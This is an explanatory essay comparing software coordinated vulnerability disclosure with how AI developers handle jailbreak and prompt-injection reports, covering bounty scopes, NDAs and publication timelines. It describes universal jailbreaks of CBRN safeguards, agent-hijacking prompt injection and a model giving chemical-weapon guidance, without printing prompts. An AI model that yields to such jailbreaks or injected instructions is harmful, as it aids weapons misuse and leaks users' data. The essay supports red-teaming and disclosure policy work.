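# Software vulnerability disclosure as a model for AI red-team confidentiality

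## How software vulnerabilities are reported and published

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is the practice of reporting a software weakness privately, allowing time for a fix, and then publishing the finding. Companies that build AI models also ask outsiders to look for weaknesses, but often require them to sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids them to reveal specified information, either for a set period or indefinitely. Researchers and developers disagree about whether AI testing should adopt CVD and how much of it would work for AI.

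In software, a vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone break a system's security policy. The usual word for AI is flaw, which is broader and covers any condition or behaviour that lets someone violate a safety, security or other policy of the system. AI red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or do harm so that its developer can deal with the weakness. Red teamers often look for a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. These safeguards are the trained refusals, separate filtering models and account controls that stop the model from giving harmful help. A universal jailbreak works consistently across many harmful requests, including, in the worst case, requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A jailbreak may reveal a model-level hazard, a danger that lies in the model's knowledge, capabilities or tendencies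 rather than in one faulty piece of code around it.

The comparison with software is most in doubt when it comes to fixing vulnerabilities. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a unit of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has coordinated software disclosures since 1988. According to its *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response*, software vendors and researchers have settled into a routine of allowing time for a fix before publication, but it is not always clear what "fixing" an AI vulnerability would mean.

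### From full disclosure to a deadline

This routine was established only after a long dispute. In the early 1990s, details of vulnerabilities circulated mainly on closed mailing lists of security experts. Bugtraq, an open list founded in 1993, let anyone post and read them, a practice its supporters called full disclosure. Rauch, a founder of the website that ran the list, defended the practice in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?* (1999). Rauch argued that reporting privately to the vendor (the company or volunteer project that maintains the product) had failed for two reasons. The person who reports a vulnerability is often not the first to find it, and attackers may already have had a working exploit (code that takes advantage of the vulnerability) for months or years. Exploits for privately reported bugs also tended to appear before the patch. Rauch's evidence was anecdotal, and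 Rauch conceded that it is hard to say how much harm a published bug would have done if nobody had published it.

Microsoft argued against publishing exploits after a year of destructive computer worms, including Code Red and Nimda. Culp (2001), who managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, wrote in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* that every one of the worms exploited a vulnerability for which someone had already published step-by-step instructions, and that some reused the published code down to the file names. Vendors had released patches as much as a year earlier, but few people had installed them, so publication had not frightened users into action. Culp added that an administrator does not need to know how a vulnerability works to install the patch. This is better evidence than Rauch's that attackers use published exploits, though it does not show what the same attackers would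 have done without them. Schneier (2001), in *Crypto-Gram*, treated the essay as part of a long-running dispute between "bug secrecy" and full disclosure.

The two sides agreed on more than their tone suggests. Rauch pointed out that many believers in full disclosure told the vendor first and posted later, and that Bugtraq encouraged this. Culp did not object to announcing, once a patch was ready, which products were at risk, how serious the risk was, and what users should do. They still disagreed about publishing exploit code, and neither offered much help to a finder whose vendor failed to act on the report.

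CERT/CC had proposed an answer a year before Culp wrote. Hernan (2000), in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, announced on Bugtraq that from 9 October 2000 the centre would publish vulnerabilities 45 days after they were reported to it, whether or not a patch existed. Many vendors preferred what they called "responsible disclosure", which set no deadline. By 2010 some were using that phrase to delay fixes for years, according to Google's *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010), which proposed 60 days as a reasonable upper limit for fixing a critical bug in widely used software. In the same month, Microsoft's *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) replaced "responsible" with "coordinated". CERT/CC also favours the newer word, because vendors and finders had used the old one to accuse each other.

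Microsoft's definition contained no deadline. The finder was to wait for a tested remedy, and only attacks already under way could justify earlier publication. Google's researchers had worked on such terms for more than a decade, with the vendor setting the date. Many fixes took over six months, and some reports never led to a fix (Project Zero, 2019). In 2014 Google set up Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in Google's and other companies' products. The team gave vendors a strict 90-day deadline, which drew criticism from vendors and fellow researchers, according to iTnews' *Google's Project Zero firms up 90-day disclosure policy*.

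So CVD refers to two rather different arrangements, and only the one with a deadline is a bargain. The finder stays silent until the deadline to give the vendor time, and in exchange the vendor gives up the power to suppress the finding, because publication no longer requires its consent.

### The steps in order

Besides the finder and the vendor, the process involves deployers, who have to install the fix. It sometimes also involves a coordinator, a neutral body that receives a report, notifies every affected developer and manages the timing of publication. CERT/CC adapts its list of phases from the international standard ISO/IEC 30111:2019. The phases sometimes run out of order or repeat, for instance when each company that receives a report has to check it again.

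Disclosure begins when an independent researcher, a hired auditor or, increasingly, an AI model reading code discovers a vulnerability. The finder then reports it privately to the vendor. Project Zero sends a detailed technical description and states its deadline in the same message, so the vendor knows the terms from the start. The private report begins the embargo, the agreed period during which the parties keep the finding from the public. CERT/CC advises finders to consider the legal implications of an NDA before reporting, which matters because some bounty programmes require permanent silence.

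When a vendor does not reply, the finder can turn to a coordinator. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the wait before doing so from 30 days to 15 for bugs that Anthropic, an AI developer, finds in other people's software. A coordinator does not have to help. CERT/CC turns down some valid reports because the bug is minor or its staff are busy (CERT/CC, *An Overview of the Coordination Process*).

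The vendor's staff then triage the report. They try to reproduce the problem, since a report may be mistaken, and rank it against their other work, often with a standard severity score. The finder and vendor can disagree at this stage. CERT/CC handles a dispute by publishing the vendor's objections together with its own assessment. Under the rules it followed until November 2026, Project Zero instead opened the report to the public with the label "WontFix" when a vendor declined to fix a bug, on the grounds that there was no reason to keep a bug secret if the vendor did not regard it as a vulnerability. Project Zero reports that vendors' triage improved considerably as a result.

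Developers fix the bug by isolating the fault, changing the code, testing the change and distributing the new version. Finders often help. Project Zero's researchers suggest patches, and have several times found that a vendor's first patch was incomplete or introduced a new vulnerability.

Manufacturers build on shared components, so one bug may affect many products, and other vendors need to hear of it before the public does. CERT/CC notifies parties that it trusts and that can contribute to a solution, and sometimes also operators of critical infrastructure that it believes to be at risk. A coordinator is useful here because private notices between vendors may not reach everyone affected. But CERT/CC also warns that a leak becomes more likely with every added party and with a longer embargo. Project Zero by default refuses to share its reports with third parties because it has seen leaks,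 slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. Both organisations have handled a great many cases and reached different conclusions, which suggests that the right breadth of notice depends on the case. The US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also coordinates disclosures. It used CERT/CC's software platform for this from 2020 and moved to its own, VINCE-NT, on 17 September 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*).

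Finally, the finder, the vendor or the coordinator publishes a description of the vulnerability and its fix. The description usually carries a CVE number, which identifies the vulnerability in a shared public catalogue. Project Zero makes the entry in its issue tracker public, and that entry often contains code that demonstrates the bug. Users still have to install the fix.

### How long the embargo lasts

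By default, CERT/CC publishes vulnerabilities after 45 days, whether or not a patch is available. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the period starts with the initial report. Under its guidance to reporters, it starts when CERT/CC first tries to contact the vendor, which is normally a small difference. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already exploiting the bug, and later if the remedy requires a change to a technical standard or to the core of an operating system. It considers 45 days difficult enough for a large organisation to meet and sees no benefit in a shorter period.

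Project Zero's best-known rule, "90+30", was in force from 2021 to November 2026. A vendor had 90 days from the report to make a patch available to users. If it missed the deadline, Project Zero published on day 90. If it met the deadline, Project Zero published 30 days after the patch, which gave users time to install it. The *90+30 policy* also allowed a vendor to request a 14-day grace period if it expected to have a patch within that time, and Project Zero then published on day 120. For bugs that attackers were already exploiting, the deadline was 7 days instead of 90.

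If a vendor received a report on 1 March and had not released a fix by day 90, Project Zero would publish the details that day, 30 May. If the vendor did release a fix, Project Zero would publish 30 days later, to allow time for installation. A fix on day 60 (30 April) therefore also led to publication on 30 May, a fix on day 85 (25 May) moved publication to 24 June, and a fix on day 10 (11 March) brought it forward to 10 April.

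Project Zero added the extra 30 days as a concession to vendors. In 2020 it had tried publishing on day 90 in every case, hoping that vendors would patch early to leave users time to update. Willis (2021), announcing the change to 90+30, reported that vendors had not patched noticeably faster and still worried about publication before most users had updated.

On 13 November 2026 Project Zero went back to the simpler rule and set a timetable for tightening it. Under this rule, which *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) calls "Full X", Project Zero publishes a bug X days after reporting it, whatever the vendor has done. X is now 90 and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. Project Zero made these changes because AI helps attackers to find the same bugs, and to work out an attack from a patch, while the embargo still runs. The table applies each version of the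 rule to a report made on 1 March.

| Fix available to users | 90+30 (2021 to November 2026) | Full 90 (current) | Full 60 (from February 2027) | Full 30 (from January 2028) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 30 May | 30 May | 30 April | 31 March |
| Day 60 | 30 May | 30 May | 30 April | 31 March |
| Day 85 | 24 June | 30 May | 30 April | 31 March |

*Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Project Zero will publish the technical details of an unfixed bug if the vendor misses the deadline, and that it no longer offers a grace period. Bugs under active attack follow a separate Google policy, and Project Zero may publish early if others have already done so or if the vendor asks. It will also still make rare allowances, as it did for Spectre and Meltdown, two hardware vulnerabilities for which it waited 216 days. Project Zero phased in the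 shorter periods because vendors had warned that a sudden cut would expose users, push its reports ahead of more serious ones, and perhaps lead some vendors to give up on the deadline.

Under 90+30, somebody had to decide whether a bug was fixed. Silvanovich writes that this had always been contentious, especially for code on a vendor's own servers, which outsiders cannot inspect. Under Full X, the publication date does not depend on that decision, so CERT/CC's difficulty about what "fixing" means for an AI model would not prevent anyone from setting a date. It would still matter a great deal for whether publishing on that date was safe.

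Anthropic shortened its disclosure deadline for the bugs it reports three days after Project Zero did. From 1 January 2027, vendors will have 30 days for vulnerabilities of high or critical severity and 45 days for the rest, down from 90 days for both. Anthropic will still withhold full technical details for 30 days after a patch to leave time for installation, and it will negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update. Project Zero declines to vary its deadline by severity, arguing that a bug's severity does not affect how likely attackers are to find it.

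### Announcing that a report exists

Under any of these rules, neither the public nor most companies that build on the vulnerable component learn anything until the embargo ends. Project Zero calls one consequence the "upstream patch gap". For example, a chip maker has a fix ready, but the phone manufacturers that use the chip have not yet added it to their own updates. In July 2025 Willis announced a trial named Reporting Transparency to narrow the gap. Within about a week of reporting a vulnerability, Project Zero publicly names the recipient and the product and gives the dates of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. Willis expected the notices to prompt manufacturers to ask their suppliers about pending fixes, and argued that they would not materially help attackers, since everyone already assumes that complex software contains vulnerabilities. Schneier (2025), in *Google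 Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had "mixed feelings" about the idea.

The trial was still running in early November 2026, shortly before Project Zero announced Full X. On 3 November, the team's public tracker listed 44 open reports from that year, 33 of them to Apple. Six more had passed their deadlines without a fix, and five of those six concerned Google's own Android and Pixel products, the oldest dating from 17 March. Under the earlier practice, an outsider could have learned this only by going through the individual bug reports. The trial has produced less on its other aim, following fixes all the way to users' devices. The tracker has a column for the first date on which a user's device is known to have been protected, but the entry is "Unknown" for 46 of the 57 closed reports.

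### Disclosure programmes and bug bounties

Most finders report to a vendor through either a vulnerability disclosure programme or a bug bounty. A disclosure programme is an organisation's open channel and rules for receiving reports, usually without payment. A bug bounty pays outsiders for valid reports. Some bounties are open to anyone, while others are limited to researchers the company invites. Invitation-only bounties are the nearest software equivalent of a contract for AI red teaming because the company chooses who tests and on what terms.

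The same commercial platforms often host both schemes, which blurs the difference. HackerOne, one of the largest such platforms, notes in *Your TL;DR Summary of The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* that vendors can use a "bug bounty platform" without paying bounties. More important for the comparison with AI, neither scheme guarantees publication. A company can fix a reported bug and pay the finder without ever telling anyone else, but this does not count as CVD.

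Governments have begun to require reporting channels. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act obliges manufacturers of digital products to adopt a coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) policy, with full compliance due in December 2027, according to HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*. Anti-hacking and copyright laws can apply to good-faith testing, so some laws also protect researchers. A legal safe harbour is a promise or rule that nobody will sue or prosecute researchers who act in good faith. France created a narrow one in 2016, for researchers who report only to the national cybersecurity agency. AI testers often also ask for a technical safe harbour, a promise that the company will not suspend their accounts for good-faith testing. People who test software on their own computers seldom need this, but anyone who tests a model on its developer's servers can suddenly lose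 access.

### What publication is for

Publishing a vulnerability helps get fixes installed. According to the CERT guide, users are far less likely to apply a patch released silently than one that comes with a clear description of the danger. Where no patch exists, users who know about the vulnerability can still protect themselves by switching off the affected service or restricting access to it. In September 2010, Google said its proposed 60-day limit was mainly meant to let users do this, not to punish slow vendors. But publication does not ensure that users act. In the case of the worms Culp discussed, the patches and warnings were both public, and most users had done nothing.

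Other people also learn from the details. According to Rauch, open discussion of buffer overruns taught ordinary programmers to avoid these bugs, in which a program writes more data than the space set aside for it can hold. Project Zero uses its published reports to argue for structural changes that make whole classes of attack harder, and defenders use the reports to check that a patch works. Attackers can study the patch itself, so withholding the details after its release protects users less than it seems to.

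Guaranteed publication also puts pressure on vendors. By 29 July 2025, Project Zero had set 90-day deadlines for 2,131 vulnerabilities that were fixed or still open on that date, and had published 95 without a patch. It reports that 95.5 per cent were fixed in time, including those fixed during the grace period. One vendor's responses became 40 per cent faster over seven years, and another vendor doubled the frequency of its security updates. There was no comparison group, and vendors had other reasons to improve over those years, so the deadline cannot explain all of the improvement. Still, researchers at Google, which runs Project Zero, had let vendors choose the publication date for the previous decade, and some of their reports had produced no result. CERT/CC gives another reason for guaranteeing publication, which is that finders who see no orderly route to it often feel they must release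 the details themselves to force the vendor to act.

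## What AI red teamers may disclose today

Researchers can usually report a way into an AI company's servers under rules that resemble those for other software, but most large developers exclude jailbreaks from their standing programmes. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for certain jailbreaks, but they choose the testers and require confidentiality. In 2026 Anthropic also opened a channel with less restrictive terms, for only one model and one kind of misuse.

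*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) quotes some of the terms that testers accept. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and has reported jailbreaks to developers. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of the same developers. Both want the terms changed, so the quoted wording is stronger evidence than their interpretation of it.

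### Which findings each company accepts

OpenAI has paid for reports of security bugs since April 2023. At the launch, Bugcrowd, which hosts the programme, said that safety problems in a model fit badly into a bounty because they are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). In March 2026 OpenAI added a public Safety Bug Bounty for dangers that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). Testers can report, for instance, an attack in which an outsider's text takes control of a user's AI agent and makes it leak private information, provided the attack works at least half the time. They can also report ways of exposing OpenAI's proprietary information or evading an account ban. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks, which it leaves to private campaigns on particular harms. It may still reward other flaws that lead directly to harm if there are "actionable,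 discrete remediation steps", so eligibility still depends partly on whether OpenAI can fix the problem.

Anthropic's security bounty on HackerOne covers the company's infrastructure and code. The version of 7 May 2026 excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (false statements a model presents as fact), but gives an email address for reporting them. On the same day, Anthropic closed its separate, unpaid disclosure programme and directed new reports to the bounty.

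When Google extended its bug bounty to AI products, it excluded jailbreaks that users carry out in their own sessions and harmful uses that other tools already make possible (Google, 2023). It kept the exclusion when it set up a dedicated AI bounty in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that researchers had by then earned more than $430,000 for vulnerabilities in Google's AI products, but that jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment problems would earn nothing under the new program. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* puts the maximum for an outstanding report at $30,000.

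Google still encourages people to report jailbreaks through the feedback tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried both a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe" and a form for reporting unlawful content. The button produced no acknowledgement, and Google states on the form that it does not guarantee any action. Both tools deal with particular responses and leave no room to describe the method behind them, so a tester with a universal jailbreak would have trouble explaining it through either. The trial could not show what Google's staff do with the reports.

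Meta accepts reports of privacy and security problems in its language models, such as a way to extract their training data. Its scope rules do not mention jailbreaks, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave count Meta among the companies that explicitly exclude them. The rules do require a bug to create a security or privacy risk, so a jailbreak that only produced dangerous text would probably not qualify.

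Elon Musk's AI company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, takes reports of security bugs through HackerOne and asks people to email its safety team about jailbreaks and prompt injection. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed the team about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. The only reply was automated. This was a report of the most serious kind, though one case is weak evidence of how the company handles reports in general.

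Finders can also report to a third party. 0DIN runs a bounty that covers models from Google, Meta, IBM, Cohere and others, although for particular models it rejects some categories of jailbreak, such as those about illicit substances. The rewards listed in 0DIN's *Program Scope* range from $500 to $15,000.

### Who may look for jailbreaks, and for what reward

OpenAI's private campaigns have concentrated on biology. The first, *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), opened in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks for users. OpenAI writes a fixed set of questions about dangerous biology, and in some rounds chemistry, that its safeguards should block. The tester must find one prompt that gets the model to answer all of them from a new chat without triggering moderation.

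The next round was OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), which had ten questions. OpenAI invited testers it had already vetted and took applications from others between 25 August and 15 September. Applicants gave their name, affiliation, track record and a 150-word plan. The first person to answer all ten questions with a single prompt would receive $25,000, and the first team to answer them all with several prompts would receive $10,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which took applications from 23 April to 22 June, had five questions and again offered $25,000. It covered GPT-5.5 only in OpenAI's Codex Desktop application.

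On 9 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) replaced the separate rounds with a standing private programme. It raised the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000, and people can now apply at any time. GPT-5.5 stayed in scope until 27 July, after which the programme covered only GPT-5.6, with later models to follow. Applicants still have to sign an NDA.

In August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak in high-risk fields such as CBRN weapons and cybersecurity (*Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*). Only invited researchers could take part, though anyone could apply for an invitation. In May 2025 Anthropic raised the maximum to $25,000 for a round on CBRN weapons (Anthropic, 2025). Participants attacked an unreleased version of Constitutional Classifiers, which are models that filter content using a written list of principles about what to block. The round ended on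 18 May, and from 22 May participants moved to a new invitation-only programme on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said it limited the number of participants so that it could answer submissions promptly.

So the testers received access to safeguards that nobody else outside the company could yet reach, as well as the chance of a reward. This makes confidentiality before release easier to understand, since the company is showing testers an unfinished product. In the GPT-5 round, however, OpenAI had already deployed the model, and any customer could have come across the same jailbreak without signing anything.

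Anthropic also has two channels that do not require an invitation. One is a web form, *Public Vulnerability Reporting*, for universal jailbreaks that draw out information about biological threats. When Anthropic first mentioned such reports in May 2025, it asked for jailbreaks that people had seen on social media or public forums, but people can also use the form to report jailbreaks they found themselves. The form is a narrow exception to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere to disclose a CBRN jailbreak safely. It does not cover chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, and Anthropic describes it only briefly, without mentioning a reward, a reply or terms for publication.

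The other open channel is a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in 2026 after the US government had temporarily cut off access to the model. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, and Anthropic does not pay for submissions.

### What stays secret, and for how long

OpenAI's one-line description of the NDA for the GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 rounds lists "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Prompts (what the tester typed) and completions (the model's replies) could help an attacker. But "findings" would ordinarily include even the bare fact that a jailbreak succeeded. "Communications" would include OpenAI's reply to a submission, so a tester who thought OpenAI had wrongly rejected a report could not publish the exchange. Project Zero, by contrast, withholds only the technical details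 from its early public notices.

OpenAI's public terms for these rounds give no end date for the secrecy, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it as indefinite. The July 2026 announcement requires an NDA but doesn't list what the NDA covers.

Anthropic's announcements of its jailbreak bounty in 2024 and 2025 do not discuss confidentiality. The clause that Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote from the CBRN programme forbids participants from revealing jailbreaks or vulnerabilities to outsiders, "even resolved ones", unless Anthropic expressly agrees. Covering resolved findings is the biggest departure from software practice, because participants must stay silent even after the fix.

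Anthropic writes that it "fully" supports researchers' right to disclose the ordinary security bugs they find, and that it asks only to coordinate the timing. It then asks them not to tell anyone else that a vulnerability even exists until the company has sent written confirmation. It sets no deadline for that confirmation and doesn't specify whether it will confirm that the bug is real, that a fix is out, or that the researcher may publish. Anthropic does promise to acknowledge a report within three business days and to make its best efforts to finish investigating promptly, but a researcher who follows the policy and never receives the confirmation has to stay silent.

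Anthropic encourages compliance with its disclosure policy mainly by offering a legal safe harbour, rather than through an ordinary NDA. The safe harbour covers only people who research and disclose in accordance with the policy, and Anthropic alone determines whether they have. Someone who published early would risk losing that protection.

OpenAI has come closer to a time limit. When it launched its security bounty in 2023, it required testers to keep a vulnerability confidential until it authorised release, which it aimed to do within 90 days of the report. Project Zero's deadline is also 90 days, but it allows publication if the company is late, whereas OpenAI's testers had to keep waiting. In a November 2025 policy, OpenAI (2025) sets no period. It asks finders to keep the details private while it works on a fix, and promises to agree a publication timetable with them once a fix or sufficient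 mitigation is in place. That policy excludes jailbreaks too. According to SecurityWeek, the Safety Bug Bounty follows the security bounty's rules, with some additions.

Meta's wording is the loosest. Its *Terms & conditions* require a finder to give the company "reasonable time to investigate and mitigate" a problem before publishing it or sharing it with others. They set no fixed period, so Meta and the finder could easily disagree about what is reasonable. But the finder does not need Meta's consent to publish. Meta's safe harbour is also unusually specific. It authorises testing under the main US anti-hacking law, rules out certain copyright claims and waives any of Meta's terms of service that would forbid the research. These terms don't help a tester much with jailbreaks, given which reports Meta accepts.

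Suppose a tester reports a flaw on 1 March and the developer fixes it on 20 March. Under the 90+30 rule, which it followed until November 2026, Project Zero would publish on 19 April, 30 days after the fix. Under the Full 90 rule that replaced it, Project Zero would publish on 30 May, 90 days after the report, regardless of when the flaw was fixed. A researcher who reported an ordinary security bug to Anthropic could publish once the written confirmation arrived, which might be earlier or later than either date. Even years later, a participant in the CBRN bounty would still need Anthropic's express consent to publish.

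Only the cyber channel for Fable 5 both covers jailbreaks and gives researchers a way to publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that researchers may publish their findings once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic. They do not mention a deadline for this channel either, so Anthropic may still be able to delay publication by not agreeing to a date.

### What the developers allow themselves

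When OpenAI and Anthropic find vulnerabilities in other companies' software, they keep more freedom to disclose them than they give to outsiders who report flaws to them. Anthropic's new 30- and 45-day deadlines apply even if the vendor never replies, but its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* states that the deadlines do not generally cover reports that outsiders make to Anthropic.

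OpenAI does not commit to strict deadlines and usually waits for the vendor's consent before publishing. However, its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) reserves the right to publish without consent if the vendor does not respond or has not acted with "appropriate diligence". OpenAI may also pass the information to CISA or to emergency response teams in other countries. It says it will generally not take part in other companies' bug bounties.

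Comparing these policies directly with the bounties for CBRN jailbreaks would be unfair, because a recipe for a biological weapon is a different sort of secret from a bug in a web browser. Anthropic's security bounty is a closer match because it covers ordinary software bugs. For such bugs, Anthropic gives other vendors a deadline but does not accept one itself.

### Telling other developers and governments

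A jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on another's, but Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes red teaming and jailbreaks. For ordinary vulnerabilities, the policy asks anyone who finds one that affects several AI services to report it to each company separately. Anthropic also promises never to restrict people from reporting similar vulnerabilities in other services. These terms seem to conflict with its request not to mention a vulnerability to any third party. They are compatible if a researcher can tell a second company about the flaw in its own product without mentioning that Anthropic has the same flaw.

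The Fable 5 channel goes further. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, participants are explicitly free to report the same jailbreak to other affected developers.

The disclosure rules for the paid jailbreak bounties are less clear. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write at one point that the NDAs prevent disclosure to governments and other developers, and at another that disclosure to other developers is "legally ambiguous". Neither OpenAI's public terms nor the clause quoted from Anthropic's programme contains an exception for either group, and the plain wording of Anthropic's clause places both "outside of the Program". But a signed contract can contain exceptions that its public summary omits, so "legally ambiguous" seems the better description. Even so, an ambiguous contract may discourage a tester from warning a second company nearly as much as a clear ban would.

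Developers can still share the findings they receive. Researchers who use Anthropic's security bounty grant the company full rights to their report data, including the right to share it with third parties to address the vulnerability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has arranged for its members to exchange information about jailbreaks. A finding can therefore reach other companies while the researcher who made it must keep it confidential, but the developer that received the report decides whether to share it.

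### Organisations that test before release

Developers also give outside organisations access to models before release. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the experience of FAR.AI, which tests for many leading developers and knows staff at others. The companies listen to its findings, but they dispute their severity, decide for themselves when to update safeguards, and do not guarantee that they will act on any particular finding. FAR.AI's standing helps it get a hearing, which independent researchers often fail to get, but does not give it anything like Project Zero's deadline.

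Red teamers can still make some results public. In the same article, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple techniques that were already public. They do not say whether this came from testing under contract. The article gives the count without naming the models or including any prompts, so readers learn how weak the safeguards were but not how to defeat them. OpenAI's bio bounty terms, which cover "findings" as well as prompts, would seem to forbid publishing even a count like this.

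### The terms beside the software bargain

The table compares software disclosure with the main channels at AI companies. The last three rows cover ordinary security or privacy bugs and are of little use to someone who has found a jailbreak.

| Arrangement | Who may report | What stays private | When the finder may publish | Telling other developers or governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software CVD with a deadline | Anyone | Technical details | On a set date, such as day 90 at Project Zero, without the vendor's consent | A coordinator may notify affected vendors and some infrastructure operators early |
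| OpenAI bio bounties | Invited testers and accepted applicants | Prompts, completions, findings and communications | No date in the public terms | No exception in the public terms |
| Anthropic CBRN bounty, as quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave | Invited testers | Any jailbreak, even a resolved one | With Anthropic's express consent | No exception in the quoted clause |
| Anthropic cyber channel for Fable 5, as described by Barton-Cooper and Gleave | Anyone, without an NDA | The jailbreak, until the agreed time | After coordinating the timing with Anthropic | Other affected developers may be told |
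| Anthropic security bounty | Researchers who follow its rules | The vulnerability's existence and details | After written confirmation, with no deadline | Similar flaws in other companies' services may be reported |
| OpenAI security reports | Outside researchers | Vulnerability details | After a fix or mitigation, on a coordinated timetable | No separate rule for finders |
| Meta bug bounty | Researchers who follow its rules | Information about the report | After a "reasonable time" | After the same "reasonable time" |

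## The case for confidentiality without an end date

OpenAI and Anthropic have both given reasons for keeping some test results private, but their bounty announcements do not explain why a tester should stay silent about a jailbreak after the company has fixed it. When OpenAI made its bio bounty permanent in July 2026, it required an NDA without giving a reason. The companies and their industry body have publicly defended secrecy about dangerous content, unreleased models and information they share with testers in confidence. Two further arguments, about variants of a fixed jailbreak and about repairs on the developer's own servers, are inferred from the companies' terms and practices.

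### Dangerous answers

Once users have installed the patch for a browser bug, its details are of little use against them, but instructions for making a nerve agent remain useful even after the AI developer blocks the prompt that produced them. A tester could never safely publish such instructions, so keeping them secret indefinitely is plainly right.

A jailbreak that still works is dangerous too. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) warn in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that exposing a technique that is not yet widely known can speed up misuse. They recommend control of information, strict access rules and "responsible disclosure practices", but do not say how long these controls should last. Members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange collections of jailbreaks in confidence, and the Forum's *Progress Update* describes some of the resources it plans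 to share with trusted parties as too sensitive to publish.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains in more detail why publication worries the company. It assumes that a non-expert trying to build a CBRN weapon would need weeks or months of guidance from a model, and would most likely get it through a universal jailbreak that anyone can find with an internet search. Discovering one independently is hard. In a public challenge against an earlier version of Anthropic's filters, 339 people got an answer to the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four got answers to all eight, and Anthropic estimates that each of them needed at least 33 hours. A published prompt would spare an attacker much of that work.

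Anthropic uses the same reasoning in its draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks. One of the four scores measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique, and it is zero if a trusted reporter keeps the technique confidential. The other three, which measure what the jailbreak gives an attacker and how easily they could use it, do not depend on secrecy.

All of this supports withholding prompts and answers, but a tester can leave those out and still report that a flaw exists, how severe it is and how long the developer took to fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that NDAs should cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but they want testers to be free to describe their work at a high level once a fix is in place or a set period has passed.

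Developers already publish results in roughly this form, as Anthropic did with its figures from the public challenge. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that the UK government's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 that worked across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI supplied. Confirming that a jailbreak exists might encourage attackers to look for it. But Anthropic already says it expects people to find new weaknesses in its safeguards, so attackers would learn little from one more confirmation.

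### Variants of a fixed jailbreak

The secrecy clause in Anthropic's CBRN bounty covers even resolved jailbreaks. It gives no reason for this, but a plausible one is that blocking one prompt may leave similar prompts working. Anthropic has language models write variations on each reported jailbreak and trains its filters on the results. An attacker could generate variations on a published prompt in the same way and look for one that the filters miss. Anthropic also concedes that some attacks will get past these defences entirely and that building a new kind of defence can take weeks or months. Until then, a jailbreak may be called "resolved" only because the reported prompt has stopped working.

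Software vendors face a milder form of this problem, because attackers can study a patch. Anthropic still endorses the security community's long-held view that responsible disclosure helps defenders more than attackers. But that view concerns software, where many outside defenders can act on a report, and hardly anyone outside the developer can repair a hosted model. The risk of variants therefore justifies withholding the details of a jailbreak for longer than those of a software bug, perhaps for years, but it doesn't justify forbidding a tester from saying that the jailbreak existed. The risk may also shrink with time, since in Anthropic's own test, training on generated variants made later attacks about twenty times less likely to succeed.

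Someone still has to judge when the variants are under control, and the developer usually knows most about that. When OpenAI finds bugs in other organisations' software, it leaves disclosure timelines "open-ended by default" because it expects AI to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which may take longer to fix properly. This is closer to a public defence of having no end date than anything in the bounty terms. But as the finder, OpenAI can still publish without the vendor's consent, and the public terms of its own bounty do not give testers that right.

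### Unreleased models and trade secrets

OpenAI's fullest explanation of its NDAs concerns those it signs with the outside organisations that assess its models before release. According to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the agreements "enable sharing of confidential, non-public information". Some assessors have received early versions of a model, versions with fewer safeguards, or the model's written reasoning, none of which an ordinary customer can see. Ahmad and colleagues add that testers often have research or business interests of their own, and that early access may give them an unfair advantage.

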